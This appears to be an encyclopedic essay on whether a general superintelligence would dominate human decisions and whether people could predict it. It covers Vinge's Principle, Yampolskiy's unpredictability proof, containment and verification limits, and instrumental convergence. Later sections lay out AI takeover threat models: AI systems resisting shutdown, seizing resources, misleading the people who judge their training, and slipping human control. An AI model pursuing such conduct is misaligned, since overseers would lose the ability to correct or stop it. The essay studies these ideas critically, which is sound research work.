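# Would a general superintelligence dominate human decisions, and could people predict it?

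## What the two claims say and where they come from

A general superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Since the 1960s, writers on AI have made two claims about such a system. One is that it would dominate human decisions, meaning it would determine the outcomes that matter most to people. The other is that people could not predict what it would do or what would result. Evidence for one claim may not support the other, but the two often appear together, sometimes in the same sentence, and are easy to confuse.

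### What counts as superintelligence

*AI as IA* (2025) quotes a common definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". This definition requires breadth as well as exceptional ability. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Google's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at only three board games, Go, chess and shogi. Bostrom calls such systems "domain-specific" superintelligence.

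*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a much higher bar than Bostrom does. Its superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. The difference from Bostrom's wording matters because organisations hold most of the power in the world, and a machine could outthink every individual alive and still lose to a ministry or an army. A claim about domination that looks strong under DeepMind's definition may therefore look weak under a less demanding one.

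The same paper considers a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. It drops this test because people would still have to use the system to get results they find worthwhile, so humans would be far from obsolete. This objection seems right about what makes a result valuable to people, but it leaves open who would choose which results to pursue.

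Any such line is a convention. Genewein and colleagues rely on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence defined as an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. The scale is continuous up to a theoretical maximum that no computer could reach, and the human level is not a special point on it. The researchers also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would limit it too.

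Some writers put the prediction claim into the definition of superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats that no group of humans could manage, and adds that it is "by definition unpredictable by us". But a definition can't settle whether greater ability makes a system unpredictable, or in what way. That is an open question that needs an argument.

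As of December 2026, no AI system meets these definitions. Current models are superhuman in many respects but, as Genewein and colleagues put it, "not yet general enough". AI has produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. It has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

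### Speed and quality

A mind could outdo people by thinking faster or by thinking better. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, distinguished the two in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Vinge called the fast kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity"; a plainer name is speed superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of thinking for the prisoner would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The prisoner would not need any idea that the masters could not have had themselves, given time.

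"Strong superhumanity", or quality superintelligence, is a mind that can think things people could not think at any speed. Vinge admits that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he uses the example of a dog's mind run very fast. He asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" and expects the answer to be no. The extra speed would only give the dog more of the kinds of thoughts dogs already have.

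The example makes the distinction clear, but it can't show that a mind could stand above people as people stand above dogs. Human thought, extended by language and mathematics, may already be so general that a mind could surpass it only in speed and scale. Much of the prediction claim depends on whether this is true. Given enough years, people could in principle work through a speed superintelligence's plan, but they might never understand a plan from a quality superintelligence. The domination claim depends less on the distinction, because the prisoner escapes by speed alone.

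Vinge thought that most speculation was about the fast kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the future. He pictured minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech, changing the size of the self to suit the problem. He argued that ideas of good and evil depend on minds being separate and stable, so they would fit such a world badly.

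### From Good's machine to Vinge's singularity

The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He answered that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species should "feel greatly humbled". Turing was describing a loss of standing, and he left open whether people would also lose control.

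I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, went further. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) started from the belief that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ..." (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind.

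The last step needs a premise that Good did not supply, namely that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. Genewein and colleagues treat this as unsettled. Self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, a quantity x grows at the rate kx² and, starting from x₀, reaches infinity at time 1/(kx₀). Exponential growth, at the rate kx, never reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions typically slow hyperbolic growth long before it reaches infinity and bend the curve into an S, but nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

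Both claims already appear in Good's paper. In his best-known line, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition implies that the machine might not be docile. On prediction, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He was more hopeful about the first machine, whose behaviour he expected to explain partly with his own theory of how the brain works. Later machines would come from other machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He thought all this more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century.

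Vinge gave his 1993 paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Besides AI, he considered three other routes to such intelligence, which were computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain.

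Vinge called the event a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann using the word in conversation for a point in ever-faster technological progress beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, while he himself considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity.

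Vinge compares how fast animals, people and machines can solve problems. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. This argument gives some support to the claim that progress would be rapid. It gives less support to the claim that every existing model would fail, because fast change can follow familiar rules, as decades of improvement in computer chips have done. That claim also requires the minds driving progress to be of a different kind, which Vinge supports mostly with the comparison to animals. He also wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor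 of ten billion, and the singularity might never come.

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. Vinge said that in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This group mostly accepted that it was possible but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

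Vinge restated his position, saying that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that, if it did, this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and still found it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly.

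He had also come to find a less extreme picture of superhuman minds more plausible. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, but supported by an enormous amount of processing outside its awareness. The mind would then resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to it easily enough but might still have no way to follow how it reached its conclusions, which would make it less predictable than this picture first suggests.

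Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that it was hard to object much to the new wording. This is both a merit and a weakness of the wording. Unlike "unknowable", which rules out any useful forecast, "less understandable than before" allows a great many. Hanson also made the practical complaint that the stronger word had become a "mental block" that kept able people from thinking past a certain date. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate, and that if the transition turned out to be gradual, doing so was "a matter of life and death". He later kept to the comparative wording in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, which describes what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" and adds that nothing need become infinite.

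The 1998 wording is about understanding and the 2005 wording is about prediction, and people can have one without the other. They understand how dice work but cannot predict a throw. For decades before anyone knew how aspirin worked, people could predict that it would relieve pain.

### Three ways to dominate, three things to predict

"Dominate" covers at least three situations. In the first, the system gets its way against people's wishes, by force or deceit, and they cannot undo it. In the second, people willingly hand choices over because the system makes them better or more cheaply, and each handover may look sensible to whoever makes it. In the third, the system only advises and people keep the formal decision, but rejecting its advice would be so harmful that they have no practical alternative to following it. Good expected something close to the third, at least in a gentle form. A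 Roanoke College page on his work includes the line that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions".

Each situation has different signs. An overpowered government cannot switch the system off. A government that has delegated too much may be able to switch it off but have no staff who still know how to do the work. Dependence on advice is the hardest to spot from outside, because a human signs every order. An observer would have to ask whether the order would have been different if the system had recommended something else.

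Intelligence alone may not lead to dominance. Michael Nielsen, one of the 1998 commentators, doubted that superintelligent machines would dominate, and compared people with bacteria. Vinge thought the comparison was a good one, because bacteria "really are undominated" despite the difference in intelligence. He suggested that superhuman minds might want different territory and leave people largely alone. But he added that some second-rate and third-rate superhumans might stay in people's territory.

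A prediction can also be about an agent's actions, the outcomes it brings about, or the society that follows once many such agents are at work. In chess, the outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes AlphaZero's moves as "beyond the comprehension of the world's smartest humans", yet expresses a willingness to bet life savings that it could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, conferring over one move a day, won a single game. Vinge's Principle, that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's exact moves could play as well as it does, concerns only actions. Vinge's own claim was mainly about the future of society, which depends on institutions and rival agents as well as on any single machine. That future could be hard to foresee even if every machine in it were easy to predict.

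Power and predictability can occur in any combination, as the table shows. The calculator and AlphaZero exist; the other two systems are hypothetical.

| System | Can people foresee its next action? | Can people foresee the outcome? | Power over human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, with pencil and paper | Yes | None |
| AlphaZero playing chess against a person | No | Yes, it wins | None off the board |
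| Machine that sets a country's interest rates by a published formula | Yes, from the formula and public data | Partly | Great |
| The superintelligence of Vinge's 1993 essay | No | No | Great |

The two properties are logically independent, but in practice they may affect each other. People hand over choices more readily when they can rely on the results, so a system with opaque methods but dependable outcomes, like AlphaZero at chess, is a natural candidate for delegation. Advice is also most useful to people who could not have worked it out themselves, and they are the least able to check it.

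## Formal arguments about predicting a more intelligent agent

AlphaZero's opponents cannot tell what it will play next, but they can be almost sure that it will win. Formal arguments support both claims. Other arguments are meant to extend these claims to general limits on what people could know about a superintelligence.

### Vinge's Principle

The usual argument about predicting moves uses Deep Blue as an example. If an amateur could predict Deep Blue's move in any chess position, they could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Amateurs do not play that well, so they cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

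Vinge's Principle generalises this to any field, holding that anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do in a field could do as well in it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, applies the principle to Deep Blue's programmers, who had to give up the ability to foresee its moves to build a program that played better than they did. Vinge ran into the problem when he tried to write a story about an artificially amplified human mind. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

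The principle applies only where it is possible to do better than the person making the prediction. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls such a field "rich", meaning that more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because anyone can work through the whole game, and a superintelligence would play it no better than a careful child. (Beating a particular human at it is a richer problem, since a player could bribe or distract the opponent.) Some very hard problems are not rich either. If the only way to find a random password is to try every possibility, a more intelligent agent can't guess any better.

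The principle also concerns exact prediction of every move. It shows that the amateur must mispredict at least one, but gives little idea of how many. Amateurs can predict many of a champion's moves, such as recapturing after losing a queen.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Suppose the amateur guesses Deep Blue's move correctly 30% of the time, and each guess is independent. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row correctly is 0.3⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. Even an amateur who guessed right 90% of the time would guess all 40 moves correctly in only about 1.5% of games.

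The result of a chess game is much easier to predict than the moves. Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, 400 gives 0.91, and 800 gives 0.99. The result becomes more certain as the gap widens, although the moves become no easier to guess. Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's term for being less sure of a smarter agent's next action while being more sure of the result.

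The 0.99 comes from the ratings, which summarize a record of past games. A general superintelligence that had just taken over running an economy would have no such record. Anyone confident that it would succeed would have to rely on its results elsewhere and assume that its ability would transfer.

Arbital sharpens the contrast between predicting moves and predicting results with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. In each position, the amateur writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. An amateur with no idea could give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, which would still honestly reflect their uncertainty. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. In any given position, the amateur assigns the same probabilities to either opponent's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

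The difference arises because RandomBlue actually plays the bad moves that the amateur only thinks Deep Blue might play. Suppose the amateur always assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that would lose the game. Deep Blue almost never plays such a move, but RandomBlue plays one on 5% of its turns, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. RandomBlue plays better as the amateur's forecasts improve. With perfect forecasts, it would play exactly like Deep Blue, which is the case Vinge's Principle describes.

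The amateur should also interpret an unexpected move in opposite ways depending on which opponent plays it. Deep Blue plays a move z only if EU(z) > EU(y) for every other legal move y, including the one the amateur thought best, where EU is Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning. So if Deep Blue plays a move to which the amateur gave a 1% chance, the amateur should conclude that the move is stronger than it looked and expect to do worse. If RandomBlue draws the same move, the amateur was probably right to think it bad.

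Only a reasoner with limited computing power can assign the same probabilities to moves and still hold different expectations about the result. With unlimited computing power, the reasoner would multiply the probabilities along every possible game, and since every complete game has a definite result, equal probabilities for the moves would give equal probabilities for the result. No person can do this calculation, because there are far too many possible games. The amateur's belief that Deep Blue will win comes instead from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

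*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same explanation using the chess engine Stockfish 17. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but neither people nor Stockfish can work them all out. Stockfish calculates more of them than its human opponent does, so a surprising move from Stockfish is evidence that the human missed a consequence.

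### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned this line of thought into a proof about superintelligence in general. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

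1. Assume that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption is false.

The opening assumption is ambiguous. If it means that a person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes, then the contradiction shows only that there is at least one they cannot predict. Someone who asks a helpful superintelligence for the sum of 17 and 25 can be confident that it will answer 42, and many of its other decisions might be just as easy to predict. But those that are hard to predict are likely to include the ones for which people wanted a superintelligence in the first place.

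The claim that a predictor could make the same decisions is sound, but it proves little about a predictor who has tools. Someone with a copy of the program, the same inputs and a faster computer could run the copy and learn the decision in advance, without being able to make that decision unaided. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the copy is doing the predicting, and Vinge's Principle is about people working without such help. But safety depends on whether people can find out the decision in advance by any means.

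Copying also has practical limits. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, including information about events that have not happened yet and people's reactions to what the original does. If the original makes random choices, the copy has to make the same ones. This is manageable for a single decision on a loan application but infeasible for a year of running a company, because the copy's operators would have to simulate the company's customers and competitors as well.

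With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out a chess engine's calculations by hand and arrive at its move, though it might take centuries. In principle, people with enough time could also think the thoughts of a speed superintelligence themselves. Such a person is "as smart as" the machine, as the proof requires, only if speed doesn't count. But then a speed superintelligence is not smarter than people, and the proof does not apply to it.

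Matching a superintelligence in one field does not make someone as smart overall. A person who foresaw all its chess moves would equal it at chess but might still know nothing about medicine. The proof is better applied one field at a time, which turns it back into Vinge's Principle. Since a general superintelligence would outdo people at nearly all mental tasks, this restricted version still covers nearly every rich field. The definition also compares a superintelligence with individuals, and a research institute with weaker AI systems might foresee much that no single member of its staff could.

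Yampolskiy accepts that approximate prediction is possible and that statistical methods can do better than chance. Chess gives a way to think about how much better. An amateur rated 800 points below an engine scores about 0.01 per game against it, but would score about 0.5 by predicting the engine's moves perfectly and playing them. The amateur's prediction errors must therefore be bad enough to account for the difference. Twenty small errors in a game could do that, but so could two disastrous ones, so someone might predict 38 moves out of 40 and still lose. The principle is therefore compatible with high average accuracy, as long as some of the failures fall on decisions that matter.

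Yampolskiy suggests, as a rough guide, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. He would measure surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. This can't be right as a general rule. A far more intelligent opponent could play noughts and crosses without ever surprising a person, and a roulette wheel constantly surprises people even though it has no intelligence.

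He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still make AI safer. His proof does not establish that impossibility, because people can know that a system will not do a certain thing without knowing what it will do. Nobody can foresee Deep Blue's next move, but anyone who has checked the part of the program that lists legal moves can be sure that the move will be legal. Whether people could get similar guarantees about harm is a question for the theory of computation.

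### Can a procedure decide whether a program is harmful?

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H's output is therefore wrong when D receives its own text, so H cannot exist.

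In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, not properties of a program's description. For example, a procedure can easily determine whether a machine's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

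In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to show that no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people. Their proof uses a hypothetical program, HaltHarm, which runs another program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I. If a procedure could always identify harmful programs, applying it to HaltHarm would show whether T stops on I, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

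This theorem is correct, but it rules out only a checker that always answers, and answers correctly, for every program and input. It allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and it doesn't stop anyone from verifying a particular program. For one program and one input, the question "is it harmful?" has a definite answer, so one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", is correct. Finding out which one takes a proof about that program.

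The published paper is more careful about the halting result than the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. It adds that the result does not make every program unpredictable, and that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. But Alfonseca and colleagues maintain that superintelligence is a special case, because they assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input is the state of the world. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but they doubt that such programs could deal with epidemics or climate change.

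*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes that assumption. It compares the theorem to the result that no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, though people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers have verified the code of an entire operating system. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The response adds that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle, because people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

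CSER's researchers have the stronger argument here, because a machine that can run any program will not necessarily run a harmful one. They also admit that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

How far people can get without a general procedure is partly an empirical question, and the Busy Beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty, now provides a good test. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with n internal states can take, or of symbols it can write, before it stops. The answer for five states was unknown when they wrote, because nobody had established whether about 40 of the machines ever stop. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the suspected answer for five.

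Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the record is 47,176,870 steps. They determined whether each of the 181,385,789 machines they needed to consider ever halts, using programs that each handle a large family of machines. The proof assistant Coq checked every step of the proof. None of the programs could decide thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine step by step.

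However, the same paper also describes some six-state machines for which nobody has yet determined whether they ever stop, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that the underlying problems are mathematically hard. Nobody designed these machines. They were found in a search through simple programs, although CSER's researchers had written that a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Developers also find neural networks by a kind of search. For some machines, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether they stop. One with 748 states stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of such axioms. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

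Predicting whether some other small machines will ever stop is as hard as solving famous problems in mathematics. One with 744 states never stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is true. Verifying a single program can therefore require a major mathematical discovery.

### Building systems that people can verify

If checking arbitrary programs is impossible, developers can try to build programs that are easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards in an arbitrary model, and requiring the system to always stop after a finite number of steps. This requirement removes the halting problem, but a system can do harm before it stops, so it still needs a proof of safety.

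A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so checking them all is possible in principle but rarely practical. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita therefore argues that a verifier of general AI cannot be infallible, complete and fast all at once. The practical course is to give up completeness and reject any system that nobody can prove safe, including some that are safe.

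He also extends the impossibility result to systems that rewrite themselves. People may be able to verify such a system at one moment, but no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. He again infers that because no algorithm works for every system, no particular self-modifying system can be verified. Developers could build a system that accepts a modification only if it comes with a proof that the safety property still holds. Such a system would reject some safe improvements, but it could keep changing.

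Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by another AI leads to an endless regress, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs auditing. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work everything out alone, but checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a small program with no knowledge of the subject can do it. The regress can therefore stop at a proof checker simple enough for people to inspect.

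The greater obstacle is defining what the proof should establish, because no one has a precise definition of harm that would cover everything a superintelligence might do. HaltHarm contains a routine that is stipulated to harm people, whereas real harm depends on what happens in the world after the program produces its output. Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can fully verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses and that deterministic systems are much easier to control. The computability results do not establish how much people could verify between these two extremes.

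Arguments based on the halting problem also have little to do with intelligence. The problem applies even to six-state machines too simple to add a list of numbers, and a superintelligence could no more solve it for all programs than people can. The argument that greater intelligence makes an agent harder to predict therefore rests on Vinge's Principle.

### Predicting outcomes from goals

Predicting that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that it is trying to win. Yudkowsky makes this point in an essay on Read the Sequences with the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict where they will end up. With three choices at each of 20 junctions, there would be about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, and he could still be confident of reaching the airport.

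That confidence depends on believing that the friend wants to get there and knows the way. It also assumes that nobody is trying to stop them, since a chess engine's victory is not predictable against an equally good engine. Even then, the passenger can predict only the part of the outcome that the goal covers. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will win still knows almost nothing about where the pieces will stand at the end. This hardly matters in chess, where players care mainly about the result, but if a superintelligence set out to eliminate a disease, people would also care about everything else it changed on the way. Yampolskiy notes that there are endless paths to any desirable state of the world and thinks that most of them are unsafe.

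In the 1998 debate, Bostrom challenged Vinge with an argument about goals, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom argued that people would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence their values. Advanced technology would then let those minds shape the world to suit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligences arrive, and treat each as an "attractor", a state towards which the world would move. Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to steer it in a good direction.

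This approach requires predicting a superintelligence's makers instead of the superintelligence itself, and it works only if they give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged this condition and treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. He also conceded that someone who knew the machine's ruling value might be unable to work out what it implied. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure would still not know what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

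### What people could predict without knowing the goal

Some predictions in the 1998 debate do not depend on a superintelligence having any particular goal. Bostrom expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. For example, a seller with rivals cannot charge far above cost for long, whatever it wants the money for. This argument requires real competition, but he suspected there might be only one superintelligence. He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

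Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and called it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. He argued that physical law lets people at least rule some things out. For example, relativity makes faster-than-light signalling very unlikely for anyone. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable, but he accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

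Limits of this kind are reliable but leave many possible actions open. Knowing that nothing travels faster than light does not help a government predict what a superintelligence will do next week. The reliability of these limits also depends on how well people know the rules, and they know the rules of physics much better than those of human psychology. Where people do not know the rules, they might not recognise that a plan would work even if they saw it in advance.

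Many goals require the same means, which makes a more informative kind of prediction possible. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make steel both need energy and equipment, and both will fail if someone switches them off. People who don't know a capable system's goal can still expect it to secure energy and equipment and to avoid being switched off. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. Arbital illustrates it with a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. Anyone who found superconducting cables inside the machine could infer that they carried power efficiently from one place to another, without knowing what the power was for.

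Yampolskiy goes too far in calling such instrumental goals "universal" among sufficiently intelligent agents. A system whose only aim is to add up one column of figures has no use for a power station, and a system that aims to switch itself off at noon will not resist being switched off. The prediction that agents will pursue these goals is most plausible for agents that have open-ended goals and long plans and can acquire resources easily and with little risk. Yampolskiy also mentions an analysis that reduces all instrumental goals to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible, but extra intelligence takes resources that an agent could often use more directly for its goal. Where the prediction holds, it is not reassuring, because such agents would seek energy and materials that people also need.

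People can also predict the large-scale behaviour of some systems without being able to predict the details. Yampolskiy quotes work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change in steps according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact pattern after a million steps is to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could sometimes ignore the small-scale detail and describe the large-scale behaviour with a simpler rule that allows shortcuts. Similarly, engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

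It is unclear how well this carries over to intelligent agents. Small details cancel out in a gas because molecules have no goals. An agent with a goal may search for a small detail that makes a large difference, as a hacker searches a million lines of code for one faulty line. Coarse prediction seems more reliable for the combined effect of many agents with different aims than for a single agent working against the forecaster.

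People who don't know an agent's goal can try to infer it. Arbital suggests looking for a short description that fits the results of the agent's past actions, and expecting future results to fit it too. But several goals can fit the same record. A system that has always given honest advice may value honesty, or it may value the approval that honest advice has earned so far. These goals would lead to different behavior only in situations where a lie would please people more, and the record may contain none. The system's design is a separate source of evidence about its goal, if people can read it.

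An unexpected action is also much harder to interpret when people don't know the agent's goals. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably bad news for its opponent because Deep Blue is built to win, while a patient can welcome a surprising prescription from an excellent doctor because the doctor is trying to cure them. If a superintelligence with unknown goals did something surprising, people could infer that it had probably found a better way to achieve those goals, but not whether the result would be good for them.

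## Arguments that decisions would pass from people to machines

People can expect a superintelligence to gather resources and resist shutdown even if they know nothing about its goals. One argument for the domination claim is that this behavior would lead to an AI taking control against people's wishes. Another is that people would hand decisions to AI one at a time, without any conflict, because rivals who do so get better results. Growiec and Prettner (2025) accept both arguments in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect AI to take over society's main decisions once it can do every economically valuable task better than people.

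Takeover and delegation require different defences. Better control over a system's goals might prevent a takeover, but it would not stop people from delegating decisions to the system, and would probably make them delegate more.

### Takeover by an AI with conflicting goals

The takeover argument has five premises:

1. Some highly capable AI systems will pursue goals, choosing actions because those actions promote the goal.
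2. Developers will not control these goals well enough to make them compatible with human interests.
3. Resources and freedom from interference help with most goals, so these systems will seek both.
4. The systems will be capable enough, and have enough of a foothold in economies and armies, to get what they seek.
5. People will lose power as the systems gain it.

If all five hold, AI systems and not people will determine the outcomes that matter most.

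Growiec and Prettner, following the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, trace the conflict in goals to the way developers train AI. People judge a system's work on many kinds of task, and training rewards whatever they approve. A system that plans ahead may learn to earn the reward by any available means, and misleading the judges is sometimes easier than doing the work well. Such a system could come into conflict with people without being conscious or hostile, for example over who gets the electricity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem, because people might come to depend on smarter machines as gorillas depend on people.

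Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute and the author of *Keep the Future Human*, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people would lose such a conflict. On his definition, people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that they could not do this with a superintelligence:

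- Control is adversarial. It sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are, and they would eventually lose whatever restrictions they began with.
- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for human control to mean much.
- Developers are racing each other, and businesses gain by delegating, so nobody will take the care that control would require.

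Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A one-hour meeting delays a decision by more than a week of office time. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explains that the staff in this analogy mean well, but they work around an executive who is hardly ever available and end up running the company themselves.

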